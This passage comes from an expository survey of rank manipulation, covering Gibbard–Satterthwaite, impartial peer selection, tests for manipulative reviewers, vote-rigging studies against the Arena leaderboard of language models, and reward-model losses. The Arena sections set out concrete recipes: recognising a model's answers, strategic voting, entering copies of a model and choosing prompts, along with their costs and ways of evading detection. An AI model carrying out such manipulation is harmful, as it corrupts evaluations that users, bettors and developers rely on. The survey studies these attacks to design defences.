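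The reply is fair as a criticism of the average-case theorems, but it should give little reassurance to someone running a ranking. Flipping votes in balanced data is one of the problems that are always easy to solve. Where finding the smallest attack is NP-hard, an attacker can usually manage a slightly larger one. Michael Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein showed this for Borda with a greedy method in which each new false label puts the chosen item first and the others in increasing order of their current points. The method needs at most one more label than the minimum. In the four-item example, it puts D first with five extra labels, which is the minimum because four would only raise D to A's existing total of 21. The heuristics that Davies and co-authors tested did better still, finding an optimal manipulation in almost all of their randomly generated elections.

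## Raters with a stake in the result

The attackers in the earlier sections want a particular result and will submit any data that produces it. A more ordinary case is a rater with a stake in the ranking, such as a student who grades classmates on a curve or a scientist who reviews rival grant proposals. This rater has an honest opinion, controls only their own answers, and misreports only if a lie brings a better result than the truth. The organiser can therefore try a strategyproof rule, under which no rater gains by reporting falsely, although this defence would not work against an outsider.

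A strategyproof rule may still be easy to poison. If the ranker always copies one fixed rater's ranking, no rater gains by lying, but an outsider can control the result by bribing that one rater.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Suppose two raters submit A, B, C, D and a third prefers B, A, C, D. Under the Borda rule, A beats B by 8 points to 7. If the third rater submits B, C, D, A instead, A falls to 6 points and B wins.

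Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that only a dictatorship, in which one rater's favourite always wins, removes this temptation. Their theorem covers every rule that takes a full ranking from each rater, picks one winner without using chance, and allows at least three items to win. With only two items, majority vote is also strategyproof, because a rater can do no better than vote for the item they prefer.

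The theorem guarantees only that some rater can gain by lying in some situation. It doesn't establish how often such situations arise or how much the rater gains, and under some rules, finding the right lie may be computationally hard.

### Does ranking everything help?

*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) shows that returning a whole ranking instead of one winner mostly doesn't leave more room for a strategyproof rule. Whether a rater gains by lying depends on which output rankings the rater prefers. Lederer assumes that raters prefer rankings with a smaller Kendall distance from their true ranking, meaning rankings that reverse fewer of its pairs. A rater whose true order is A, B, C would therefore prefer B, A, C, which reverses one pair, to C, A, B, which reverses two.

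A rule is anonymous if it treats all raters alike, and unanimous if its output puts one item above another whenever every rater does. The main theorem is that no anonymous and unanimous rule is strategyproof if there are at least five items and an even number of raters, or four items and a number of raters divisible by four. With four items, some restriction on the number of raters is necessary, because a computer search found rules that meet all three conditions for three or five raters. With three items or fewer, the Kemeny rule is strategyproof with suitable tie-breaking.

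A computer did most of the proof. With two raters and five items there are 14,400 possible sets of rankings, and a rule has to choose one of 120 outputs for each. Lederer wrote the three conditions as a logical formula with 227,880 variables and about 59 million clauses, and a solver showed in under a minute that the formula cannot be satisfied. Two short arguments extend the result to more items and more raters. A strategyproof rule for more items could be turned into a rule for five items by adding dummy items at the bottom of every ranking, and a rule for more raters could be turned into a rule for two raters by copying each rater. A separate proof-checking program has verified the whole argument.

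Another theorem does not assume anonymity and also covers odd numbers of raters. It applies to rules that return the majority's order whenever the majority preferences contain no ties or cycles. No such rule is strategyproof with at least four items and at least nine raters, except possibly with 10, 12, 14 or 16 raters.

Under the Kemeny rule, a rater can sometimes bring the consensus closer to their true ranking by submitting a false one. In one example, five raters have the true rankings ABCD, CDAB, DBAC, BCDA and ADCB. The consensus is DABC, which has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the raters, 13 in total. It reverses four of the six pairs in the fourth rater's ranking, BCDA. If that rater submits CBDA instead, the consensus becomes CDAB, which reverses only three pairs of their true ranking.

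To measure how much a liar can gain, Lederer counts the pairs on which the output agrees with the rater's true ranking. The incentive ratio of a rule is the largest possible value of

$$\frac{\text{pairs that agree after the best lie}}{\text{pairs that agree after an honest report}}$$

over all sets of rankings and all raters. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1. The lie in the example raises the count from two to three, a ratio of 1.5, but the worst cases are much worse.

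| Rule | Incentive ratio with $m$ items | With ten items |
|---|---|---|
| Borda and other rules that give points for places | unbounded | unbounded |
| Kemeny | between $m(m-1)/2-m$ and $m(m-1)/2$ | 35 to 45 |
| Minimal Compromise | $m-2$ | 8 |

Three items are enough to make the Borda ratio infinite. Suppose six raters submit the six possible orders of A, B and C, one each. All items tie on 6 points, and an alphabetical tie-break gives A, B, C. The rater who wants C, B, A disagrees with this ranking on every pair. By submitting B, C, A instead, that rater changes the output to B, A, C and now agrees with it on one pair. The ratio of pairs agreed on after the change to pairs agreed on before is one divided by zero, which counts as infinity. The ratio therefore exaggerates small gains by raters who start with no pairs in agreement. Still, Lederer shows that under Borda such a rater can sometimes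 go from zero to about $m^2/4$ pairs, roughly half of them.

Bradley–Terry and HodgeRank share the unbounded ratio, since they give the Borda order on complete labels.

The Minimal Compromise rule orders items by the worst place any rater gives them. Its ratio is the lowest possible for a unanimous rule that scores each item by how often it appears in each place. But it would protect poorly against poisoning, because a single false label that puts an item last gives that item the lowest possible score. Even without poisoning, each item in a large group's rankings will probably come last for at least one rater, and the tie-break then decides the whole ranking.

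### When the raters are the items

In peer grading, grant review and elections within a committee, people rank one another. Researchers usually assume that each person cares only about their own place and will otherwise give an honest opinion. This assumption allows a much narrower set of preferences than the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does, which makes a useful guarantee called impartiality possible. A rule is impartial if a person's report cannot affect their own place or, when the rule uses chance, their probability of getting any particular place.

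Counting nominations is not impartial, because even if you cannot nominate yourself, you can help yourself win by withholding a nomination from your closest rival. In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) let each person nominate any number of others and asked how close an impartial rule can come to choosing the $k$ people with the most nominations. A rule that uses no randomness can do arbitrarily badly. To see this for $k = 1$, suppose two people nominate each other, there are no other nominations, and the rule picks the first person. If the second person withdraws their nomination, impartiality requires that they still lose, so the rule picks someone with no nominations even though the second person has one. Alon and colleagues prove that the same failure occurs for every $k$ smaller than the number of people.

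One remedy is to split people into groups at random. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) describes a version for choosing one winner, in which a coin flip makes each person either a voter or a candidate, and the candidate with the most nominations from voters wins. Candidates' nominations don't count, and voters can't win, so nobody's nominations can affect their own chance of winning.

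In an example with four people, B, C and D nominate A, and A nominates B. The coins can fall in 16 equally likely ways.

| Result of the coin flips | Ways | Average nominations held by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| A is a candidate and at least one other person votes | 7 | 3 |
| A votes and B is a candidate | 4 | 1 |
| A and B both vote, and C or D or both are candidates | 3 | 0 |
| All four land in the same group, so the rule picks at random | 2 | 1 |

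The winner has 27/16, or about 1.7, nominations on average, compared with 3 for A. A wins only 47 per cent of the time, despite having every possible nomination.

Alon and colleagues proved that the winner always has, on average, at least a quarter as many nominations as the most popular person. The guarantee can't be higher for this rule because, if there is only one nomination, it counts only when the nominee is a candidate and the nominator a voter, which happens a quarter of the time. Fischer and Klimm show that the guarantee rises to 3/8 when the most popular person has two nominations and to 0.44 when they have ten. As the number of winners $k$ grows, the ratio between the best possible total and the expected one approaches 1, provided the organiser increases the number of groups with $k$.

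A selection rule is impartial if people's own nominations don't affect their chance of winning. No impartial rule that picks one winner can guarantee that the winner's expected number of nominations is more than half the highest number anyone received. When two people nominate each other and no one else is nominated, at least one of them has no more than an even chance of winning. If that person withdraws their nomination, their chance stays the same because the rule is impartial, but they now hold the only nomination. The highest number of nominations is then one, and the winner's expected number is at most one half.

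Fischer and Klimm reach this limit with a rule that considers people one at a time, in random order, and keeps a current leader. For each newcomer, the rule counts the nominations from everyone already considered except the leader. The newcomer takes the lead if this count is at least as high as the leader's count was on taking the lead. Excluding the leader's nomination prevents leaders from defending themselves by withholding it. In the four-person example, A loses only when first in the order, so A wins 75 per cent of the time and the winner holds 2.5 nominations on average.

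The guarantees are better outside the hard cases with few nominations. *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023) reports that the same rule guarantees two-thirds if everyone must nominate exactly one person. *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (2014) shows that the rule's guarantee approaches three-quarters if the most popular person has enough nominations.

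Some organisers won't accept a lottery for a prize. In *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, Holzman and Moulin (2013) study rules without chance in which each person nominates one other person. They prove that no impartial rule of this kind can ensure both that the winner has at least one nomination and that anyone nominated by everyone else wins. Their rules divide people into districts. Anyone with a majority of nominations from their own district becomes a local winner. If there are several local winners, everyone else's nominations decide between them. If there are none, the prize goes to a person chosen in advance, who may have no nominations.

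### Impartial rankings and fixed numbers of winners

A full ranking is harder to make impartial, because every place has to go to exactly one person. The simplest approach is to split people into two halves, have each half rank the other, and interleave the two lists. If the two best people land in the same half, the second-best can finish no higher than third. With four people, this happens a third of the time.

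Kahng, Kotturi and colleagues (2018) prove in *Ranking Wily People Who Rank Each Other* that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. They construct a case in which the other raters leave everyone almost level, so Borda ranks one person first or last depending on which of two ballots that person casts. An impartial rule can't use the person's own ballot to place them, so for at least one of the two ballots it has at least an even chance of misplacing them by a third of the list or more.

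They propose two algorithms that can use any aggregation rule based on pairwise vote shares, which includes Borda, Kemeny and, for complete labels, Bradley–Terry.

- **Committee.** A random committee ranks everyone else. Each member's place depends only on the other members, and every member has their own reserved slots in the final list so that two members never compete for the same one.
- **k-Partite.** Each of $k$ random groups ranks everyone. A lottery then usually gives each person a place that some group other than their own chose for them.

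Kahng and colleagues prove that, in a large enough population, k-Partite very probably gives each person a place that the original rule would also have given them after a small change in the vote shares. In this guarantee, $k$ is about $(n/\ln n)^{1/3}$ for $n$ people, and both the chance of failure and the change in vote shares can be as large as $4/k$. With 1,000 people, $k$ is 5 and $4/k$ is 0.8, which guarantees almost nothing. Reducing $4/k$ to 0.1 takes about 880,000 people.

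In simulations with 8 to 40 people whose rankings scattered around a common order, however, the impartial algorithms produced rankings that agreed with the raters on nearly as many pairs as the Kemeny ranking did. k-Partite's results varied most because it sometimes places a person essentially at random.

Funding bodies usually need a fixed number of winners instead of a full ranking. They could divide the applicants into clusters and take the same number from each, using only reviews from outside the cluster, but this works badly if the best applicants fall into the same cluster. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (Aziz, Lev and colleagues, 2016) instead uses the reviews to set the number of winners from each cluster. Every reviewer divides one point among people outside their own cluster, and each cluster gets winners in proportion to its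 points. Because reviewers must give away the whole point, they can't raise their own cluster's share by being harsh to everyone.

In their example, eight people in four clusters compete for five places, and the clusters' shares are 1.22, 1.22, 1.02 and 1.55 places. A lottery rounds these shares to whole numbers while keeping each cluster's average number of places equal to its share. Every cluster gets one place, and the fourth has about a 55 per cent chance of getting the fifth place as well. Aziz and colleagues report that their method selected more of the best candidates in simulations than any earlier strategyproof method. One of those methods, Credible Subset, sometimes selects nobody, which can happen a third of the time with ten places and five reviews per person.

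### Do people misreport?

Giving up accuracy for impartiality is worthwhile only if raters would otherwise lie. Stefano Balietti and two co-authors tested this in 2016 with the Art Exhibition Game, in which participants made pictures, competed for a place in an exhibition and reviewed one another's work. Stronger competition led to more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers.

Participants in the experiment gave scores. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) points out that a selfish reviewer's best strategy with scores is always to give every rival the lowest one. The experimenters could detect this by comparing the scores with a truthful reference. Manipulation is harder to detect in rankings, because each reviewer has to put someone first and someone last, and the best lie depends on the reviewer's own position.

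The test that Stelmakh and colleagues propose for rankings has three steps.

1. For each reviewer, compare the place their own work received with the average place it would have received had they ranked their assigned works at random. Add up these differences over all reviewers.
2. Reassign the authorship of the works at random many times, never making anyone the author of a work they reviewed, and recompute the total each time.
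3. Report manipulation if the real total favours the reviewers more than, say, 95 per cent of the reshuffled totals do.

If reviewers are honest, their rankings don't depend on which work is theirs, so the real total should look like the others. The false-alarm rate is then at most 5 per cent, as long as the organiser assigned the works at random and honest reviewers' tastes are unrelated to their own work. The test works better with trusted rankings, such as an instructor's, which show what each lie would have achieved if everyone else had been honest.

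To see how people lie, the researchers had 55 students play a game with 20 positions. Each player had a value from 1 to 20 and ranked four others whose values they could see. The researchers told players to manipulate their rankings, which were combined using the Borda rule. Players faced programs that ranked honestly in the first four rounds and one another in the fifth.

| Round | Players who reversed the true order | Players who put their closest rivals last | Detection with trusted rankings | Detection without |
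|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37% | 61% | 17% |
| 2 | 33% | 53% | 57% | 2% |
| 3 | 5% | 93% | 87% | 16% |
| 4 | 3% | 96% | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 6% | 78% | 9% | 8% |

The percentages of players exclude those whose strategy the researchers couldn't classify. Reversing the true order doesn't help a player on average, but ranking the closest rivals last helps a player in any position when the others are honest. For example, a player with a value of 10 who sees rivals with values of 16, 12, 7 and 2 would rank them from farthest to closest, as 2, 16, 7, 12. Nearly all the students found this strategy within four rounds.

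Without trusted rankings, the test's detection rate was little higher than its false-alarm rate in several rounds, because the test compared each manipulated ranking with other players' manipulated rankings. The researchers attribute the weak result in round 5 to an unlucky assignment of players. An organiser who suspects widespread manipulation would need some independent judgments to compare rankings against before using the test. Because the students were following instructions, their behaviour shows how people manipulate but doesn't show how often reviewers do so at a conference or funding agency.

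In a pilot, the US National Science Foundation had applicants review one another's proposals and, to reward good reviewing, gave bonus points to those whose rankings agreed with the consensus. Michael Merrifield and Donald Saari originally designed the scheme for allocating telescope time. It deliberately lets applicants' reviews affect their own chances, so it is not impartial. Aziz and colleagues object that it rewards reviewers for guessing what others will think, but they concede that removing the bonus might be worse, because applicants could then gain by marking down their rivals.

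### Friends, coalitions and outsiders

Impartiality removes one reason to lie, but it doesn't reward honesty. A reviewer whose report can't affect their own result may put in less effort or use the report to help a friend. They may also care who finishes above them. Kahng and colleagues give the example of job applicants who rank one another, where the third-placed applicant is more likely to be hired if the first two are weak. A stricter form of impartiality would prevent people from influencing who ranks above them, but Kahng and colleagues found that it seems to rule out any reasonable approximation of Borda.

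Two people can also agree to nominate each other. Alon and colleagues prove that a rule that resists even pairs is nearly useless. Suppose nobody has any nominations and the rule must choose $k$ of $n$ people. At least two of them each have a chance of no more than $k/(n-1)$. If these two nominate each other, a rule that resists pairs can't let both gain, so one of them still has a chance no higher than $k/(n-1)$. If that person then withdraws their own nomination, they become the only person with a nomination, but impartiality keeps their chance the same. With 100 people and ten places, the only person with any support would have at most about a 10 per cent chance of selection, roughly the same as in a plain lottery.

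An owner with two entries under different names can use each account's report to help the other account's entry, just as a pair of friends could.

Impartial rules can make an outside attack easier, because they often let fewer people decide each place. An attacker who controls 8 of 40 raters has a fifth of the votes if everyone's ranking counts. If the organiser instead draws a committee of five, one of the sizes that Kahng and colleagues simulated, the attacker has about a 4.6 per cent chance of controlling a majority of it.

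## Tests on public leaderboards of language models

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a website where anyone can vote on which language model gives better answers. A visitor types a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer anonymously, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, counting each tie as half a win for each side, and rescales them so that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-scoring model.

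Researchers have studied Arena more than any other live ranking. Its method is public, anyone can vote, and it has released large sets of past votes. Money is also at stake. Arena began as a Berkeley research project in 2023 and reached a valuation of $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). People also bet on the ranking. Struct's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of November* lists $514,000 of trading on one bet on who would lead the leaderboard at noon on 30 November 2025.

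Leaderboard scores are close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the top model beat the 20th in only 58 per cent of comparisons. That is a gap of 56 points, or about three points per place, so a small change in a score can move a model several places.

Nearly all the tests below avoid corrupting the real ranking by adding, deleting or copying votes in a stored data set and then refitting the scores. They show how a given number of votes would affect the ranking if Arena counted them all.

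### Voting for one model

Hiding the models' names does little to stop people from voting for a favourite, because a model can be recognised from its answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) trained simple text classifiers that recognised a chosen model's answers with more than 95 per cent accuracy in most cases. A company would find its own model even easier to recognise.

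They then simulated an attacker using 1.7 million stored votes. The attacker identified the target model with 95 per cent accuracy, voted for it whenever it seemed to be present and otherwise abstained.

| Model | Starting place | Votes it already had | False votes to reach first | Battles needed to cast them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2 | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
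| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 19,307 | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The attacker needs far more battles than votes because each of the roughly 130 models appears in only about 1.5 per cent of random pairs. A model with many votes is also harder to move. Pushing GPT-4o from third to fourth took 3,125 votes, while pushing GPT-4o mini from fourth to fifth took 163. Near the bottom of the table, 381 votes lifted a model four places.

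Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that an attack on a leaderboard without defences would cost about $440, almost all of it for training the classifier. Defences raise the cost of each account or each action. For example, if Arena rejected repeated prompts, the attacker would have to train a new classifier for every prompt, at about $2.20 each. At that price, the 206,000 battles for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $450,000. This defence would do little against a model whose answers carry a hidden mark that the attacker can read.

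The researchers told Arena about the problem in August 2024. The site already had bot detection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and it began adding CAPTCHAs and logins. The researchers also proposed a statistical test that flags users whose votes differ too much from those of ordinary visitors. In battles that didn't include the target model, the test caught attackers who voted at random but missed those who voted according to the public ranking. Arena could catch them too by publishing slightly altered scores and looking for users whose votes match the alterations, but this would make the leaderboard less accurate.

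### Votes between two other models

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears skips about 98 per cent of battles. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) use those battles too in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. This works because Bradley–Terry fits all the scores together, so a vote between a rival and a third model can also narrow the target's gap to that rival. On Arena, where some pairs meet much more often than others, even a vote that involves neither the target nor the rival can change the gap slightly.

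For each battle, the main attack refits the scores under every option (a win for either model, a tie or no vote) and chooses the one that most improves the target's score relative to the model one place above it. A second version needs only the published scores and estimates the effect of each vote with the Elo formula used in chess.

With 20,000 new battles and all the models identified, both versions raised the targets by about ten places on average, while voting only in the target's own battles raised them by about four. But an attacker who abstains whenever the target is absent casts only about 300 votes in 20,000 battles, so each vote raises the target far more on average. Which attack is more effective therefore depends on whether the site limits battles or votes.

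The target model still rose five or six places when it never appeared in any of the attacker's battles, and four to six when the attacker could not identify the models in half of the battles. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain by about one place at most.

Min and colleagues also tested defences. Suspending users who abstain many times in a row removed about 80 per cent of the gain from target-only voting. The statistical test for unusual users caught their main attack, but when the attacker cast about 20 per cent of votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20 per cent and the attack lost less than 15 per cent of its effect. They also tried discarding every vote against a model with more than a 70 per cent chance of winning, but the attack still raised its target by six or seven places. This filter would also distort a ranking based on honest votes, because a 70 per cent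 favourite should lose three times in ten, and deleting those losses exaggerates the score gaps.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, found a simpler rule, in which the attacker votes for the target when it appears and otherwise votes for the answer they like less. The attacker has to recognise only the target model. Votes for worse answers pull all the scores closer together, so the votes for the target move it above more rivals.

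One test used about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models, with at most 10,000 strategic votes. The simple rule raised models by up to 15 places. A slower method, which refits the scores to choose each vote, raised them by up to 20 places and raised 23 of the 55 by more than ten. The simple rule worked better near the top, bringing 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the slower method. Fewer than 2,000 strategic votes raised many models by two or three places.

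### How few votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, ask how many existing votes someone would have to delete to change the leader. Trying every small set of votes would take too long, so they estimate the effect of each vote separately. Give vote $n$ a weight $w_n$, which is 1 if the vote stays and 0 if it goes. Let $x_n$ have a 1 for the first model in the battle, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere, and let $y_n$ be 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost. The effect of the vote's weight on the gap between models $a$ and $b$ is then

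$$\frac{\partial(\hat\theta_a-\hat\theta_b)}{\partial w_n}=(e_a-e_b)^\top H^{-1}x_n\,(y_n-p_n),$$

where $p_n$ is the fitted probability that the first model wins and $H$ is the weighted Laplacian from the earlier discussion of leverage, with one score fixed so that the matrix has an inverse. (The printed formula has an extra factor of $p_n(1-p_n)$, which looks like a misprint.) The last factor is larger for upsets than for expected wins.

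The method deletes the votes that do most to keep $a$ ahead of $b$, then refits the scores exactly. Every change of leader it reports therefore does occur, although deleting fewer votes might also have been enough.

Deleting two of 57,477 Arena votes moved one version of GPT-4 past another into first place. In those two votes, the second-placed version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Arena has also published ranks that treat models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap. Under that system, changing which models were in first place took 29 deletions.

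These numbers partly reflect how close the top two models were. Deleting a random 1 per cent of the votes changed the leader in 23 of 100 trials, so the order of the two was uncertain even without an attack. In the other data sets tested, random deletion never changed the leader, but deleting a few chosen votes often did. On Vision Arena, which compares models that interpret images, deleting 28 of the 29,845 votes was enough.

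The ranking on MT-bench, a smaller benchmark, was much harder to change and required deleting 92 of 3,355 human votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and carefully designed questions may explain this. Another possible reason is that MT-bench ranks only six models, whose scores may be further apart.

An outsider can add votes to Arena but can't delete them. Using the same 57,477 votes, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed three flips, five deletions or nine additions to change the leader. Their number of deletions may be higher because they treated ties differently. The nine additions worked even when the favourite won every added battle, because the attacker chose which models met. Arena chooses the pairs itself, which is one reason the voting attacks above needed hundreds of votes. Moving a model far enough ahead of a rival that their confidence intervals no longer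 overlapped took about 13 times as many changes on average across data sets.

### Choosing prompts and entering copies

Fleisig and colleagues also studied attacks that need no dishonest votes. They start from the idea that Bradley–Terry implicitly ranks items by Borda score, so a model's rank depends on its record against every other model, including weak ones. Arena's data aren't balanced, so the match with Borda isn't exact, but Borda's known weaknesses are still a good guide to which attacks might work.

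One of those weaknesses is that adding candidates can change the order of the existing ones. Suppose there are ten votes per pair, B beats A by 6–4, A beats C by 8–2 and B beats C by 7–3. B leads with 13 wins to A's 12. If someone enters an identical copy of C and it gets the same results as C against A and B, then A and B tie on 20 wins. With a second copy, A leads by 28 to 27, even though no one voted dishonestly and B still beats A head to head.

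An attacker can reverse the order of two models by entering copies of a third only because the results don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. If they did, the better of the two would do better against every opponent, and the copies couldn't reverse their order except by chance. Real models do better against some opponents than their scores predict, and an attacker can enter more copies of those opponents.

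For each target, the researchers added up to ten copies of the other model that helped it most. One target rose from 19th to 4th, but most gained between one and seven places. The copies repeated the original battles exactly, including any lucky results. Real copies would play new battles, so their effect would be less predictable.

An attacker can also raise a model's rank by choosing prompts that suit it. If the model is unusually good in one language, the attacker can submit many prompts in that language and vote honestly. In the tests, up to 10,000 such battles raised models by as many as 15 places. One model went from 33rd to 18th with prompts in Hungarian, and another from 46th to 32nd with prompts in Scots.

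Some of this gain may also be luck. The researchers used any language with at least 20 battles and copied the existing results instead of collecting new ones, so a few lucky wins could count thousands of times. In their regression, models gained more when the chosen language had fewer battles, which supports this explanation. But part of the gain is probably real, because dividing the prompts by type, such as mathematics or creative writing, still produced gains of up to 14 places.

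Adding copies and then choosing prompts raised one model by 45 places, but only nine models gained more than ten places this way, compared with 23 from the slower voting method.

For all these attacks, the models that gained most tended to sit just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores.

**Larger leaderboards.** Fleisig and colleagues varied the data set from a quarter to twice its original size and found that manipulating the same share of votes produced about the same gain. The number of false votes needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to the total. This agrees with the earlier leverage calculations, but the test was almost certain to show it, because resampling the same battles leaves the gaps between models about the same. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes. If the pattern holds there, gaining two or three places would take about 100,000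 false votes, compared with 2,000 in the smaller set.

**Harmonic weights.** To limit the effect of copies, the researchers borrow a variant of Borda that gives an item $1/r$ points for place $r$, so the differences between low places count for little. They first rank the models by their head-to-head results and then weight the wins of the model in place $r$ by

$$(1-\beta)+\frac{\beta}{r}.$$

With $\beta=0$, this is ordinary Bradley–Terry.

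| $\beta$ | Largest gain from copies | Average gain | Tau with the ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.63 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer a value of 0.75, which nearly halves the largest gain but slightly raises the average gain. It also reverses about 40 of the 1,485 model pairs even without an attack. A value of 0.5 seems a better compromise because it lowers both gains and reverses about half as many pairs. Fleisig and colleagues tested the weights only against copies, so the effect on false votes is unknown.

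Kiribati has used ordinary Borda for some elections, and Nauru uses the harmonic version. Fleisig and colleagues cite research that found strategic voting and nomination in both countries, but they had much less effect in Nauru.

One suggested defense against attacks that use prompts is to group similar prompts and give each group equal weight. Someone would still have to choose the groups, and that choice would also affect the ranking.

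### Entering copies of your own model

A company can also enter several copies of its own model. Each copy is scored on its own battles, so the scores differ slightly by chance, and the company benefits from the highest one. Hays and colleagues show that this can work even when every vote is honest and the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right.

If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10 per cent chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36 per cent. A copy also changes the scores of the other models, which could hurt the company. But Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and enough votes per pair, an extra copy helps any company whose model has a real chance of winning a ranking the company cares about but is not certain to win it.

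In a simulation that treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true scores, some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. Gains were larger on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair, where luck matters more.

Banning copies is difficult because a company can disguise them with small changes. Hays and colleagues instead propose that each company rank its own models in advance. Arena would then cap each model's score at that of any model the company ranked above it. Suppose a company ranks copy 1 above copy 2, but copy 1 scores 1,450 and copy 2 scores 1,462. Arena would lower copy 2's score to 1,450. If the scores were reversed, both would stand. The company's best score is always copy 1's, so the company gains almost nothing by entering copy 2.

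The rule relies on each company's ranking of its own models, so a wrong ranking can make the leaderboard less accurate. A company may misrank its models deliberately, for example by placing a free model above a slightly better paid one so that an unlucky score for the paid model doesn't lower the free model's score. One version of the rule reduces this problem by ignoring the company's order whenever the votes clearly separate two models.

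### What has happened on the live site

In the clearest live test, described by Hays and colleagues, Shivalika Singh and co-authors entered identical copies of models on Arena and found one copy ranked several places above the other. The copies' confidence intervals overlapped, as they should for identical models, but anyone who read only the ranks would have thought the models differed.

The same researchers criticised how Arena treats different companies. The technology news site The Decoder reports that they found Arena showed models from Google and OpenAI most often and had removed 205 of 243 models without explanation. Arena's operators rejected the study's conclusions. The researchers were also concerned that companies can test several versions privately and release only the best. Private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests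 alongside 400 public models. Hays and colleagues argue that companies gain no advantage from lucky votes in private tests as long as Arena collects new votes after release.

In another incident, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model that it had tuned to appeal to voters, and this version reached second place. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed that it was the same as the public release, which wrote quite differently. LMArena then tightened its rules. The ranking correctly reflected what voters liked, and no false votes were involved, but it described a model the public couldn't use.

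There is much less evidence of organised false voting. In January 2025, Arena told Huang, Nasr and colleagues that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. An anonymous forum user has since claimed to have moved the ranking with automated votes and made thousands of dollars by betting on it. Arena replied that its defences would have stopped such an attack, and neither side has published enough to show who is right. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no manipulation has occurred, because the simulations suggest that a careful attacker would be hard to detect.

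Betting also means that an attack may only need to work until the bets are settled. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, from a company that writes about bot abuse, describes a June 2026 case on the music service Spotify. A song briefly topped the US chart, and a betting site paid out on that result. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth. Nobody has shown that a bettor bought the streams. A market on which company has the best AI model at the end of 2026 has a similar weakness. It will pay out according to Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 December, even if Arena corrects the leaderboard later.

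## From a list of scores to a reward model: what carries over in the mathematics

A model on Arena takes part in thousands of battles, and its score summarises those battles. A reward model, whose scores developers use to train a language model, has to score answers that no rater has compared. Leaderboards and reward models use the same formulas, but their comparison data are structured differently, which changes how far the effect of a false label can spread.

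### How an ordering trains a reward model

A rater reads a prompt $x$ and orders $k$ answers to it. The network computes a score $r(x,y)$ for each answer $y$, and these scores take the place of the $\theta$'s in the earlier formulas. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, summed over all prompts. One common loss is the negative logarithm of the Plackett–Luce probability of the rater's ordering. The other averages the Bradley–Terry loss over the pairs that the ordering implies:

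$$-\frac{1}{k(k-1)/2}\sum_{y_i\succ y_j}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used the second loss for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, and the training set covered 33,000 prompts. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one data set, the network overfitted in a single pass, because pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated. They therefore processed each prompt's pairs together and divided the loss by the number of pairs. This also limits poisoning, because without the division a false ranking of nine answers would have six times the weight of a false ranking of four.

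Researchers still use both losses. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses Plackett–Luce on lists of up to eight answers. If the label contains ties, the method sums the probabilities of all strict orders consistent with it. The system first writes an evaluation of the whole list and then scores each answer with that evaluation as context.

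The rater is now often another AI system. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) give a language model Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and ask it to pick the best answer in a list. They remove that answer and ask again until every answer is ranked, which follows the Plackett–Luce procedure literally. Their reward is a weighted sum of 89 scores for behaviours such as overstating certainty, and they fit the weights to these rankings. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) have a vision-language model rank three to five images of a robot arm at work, and train reward models with each of the two losses.

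### Free scores would confine the damage

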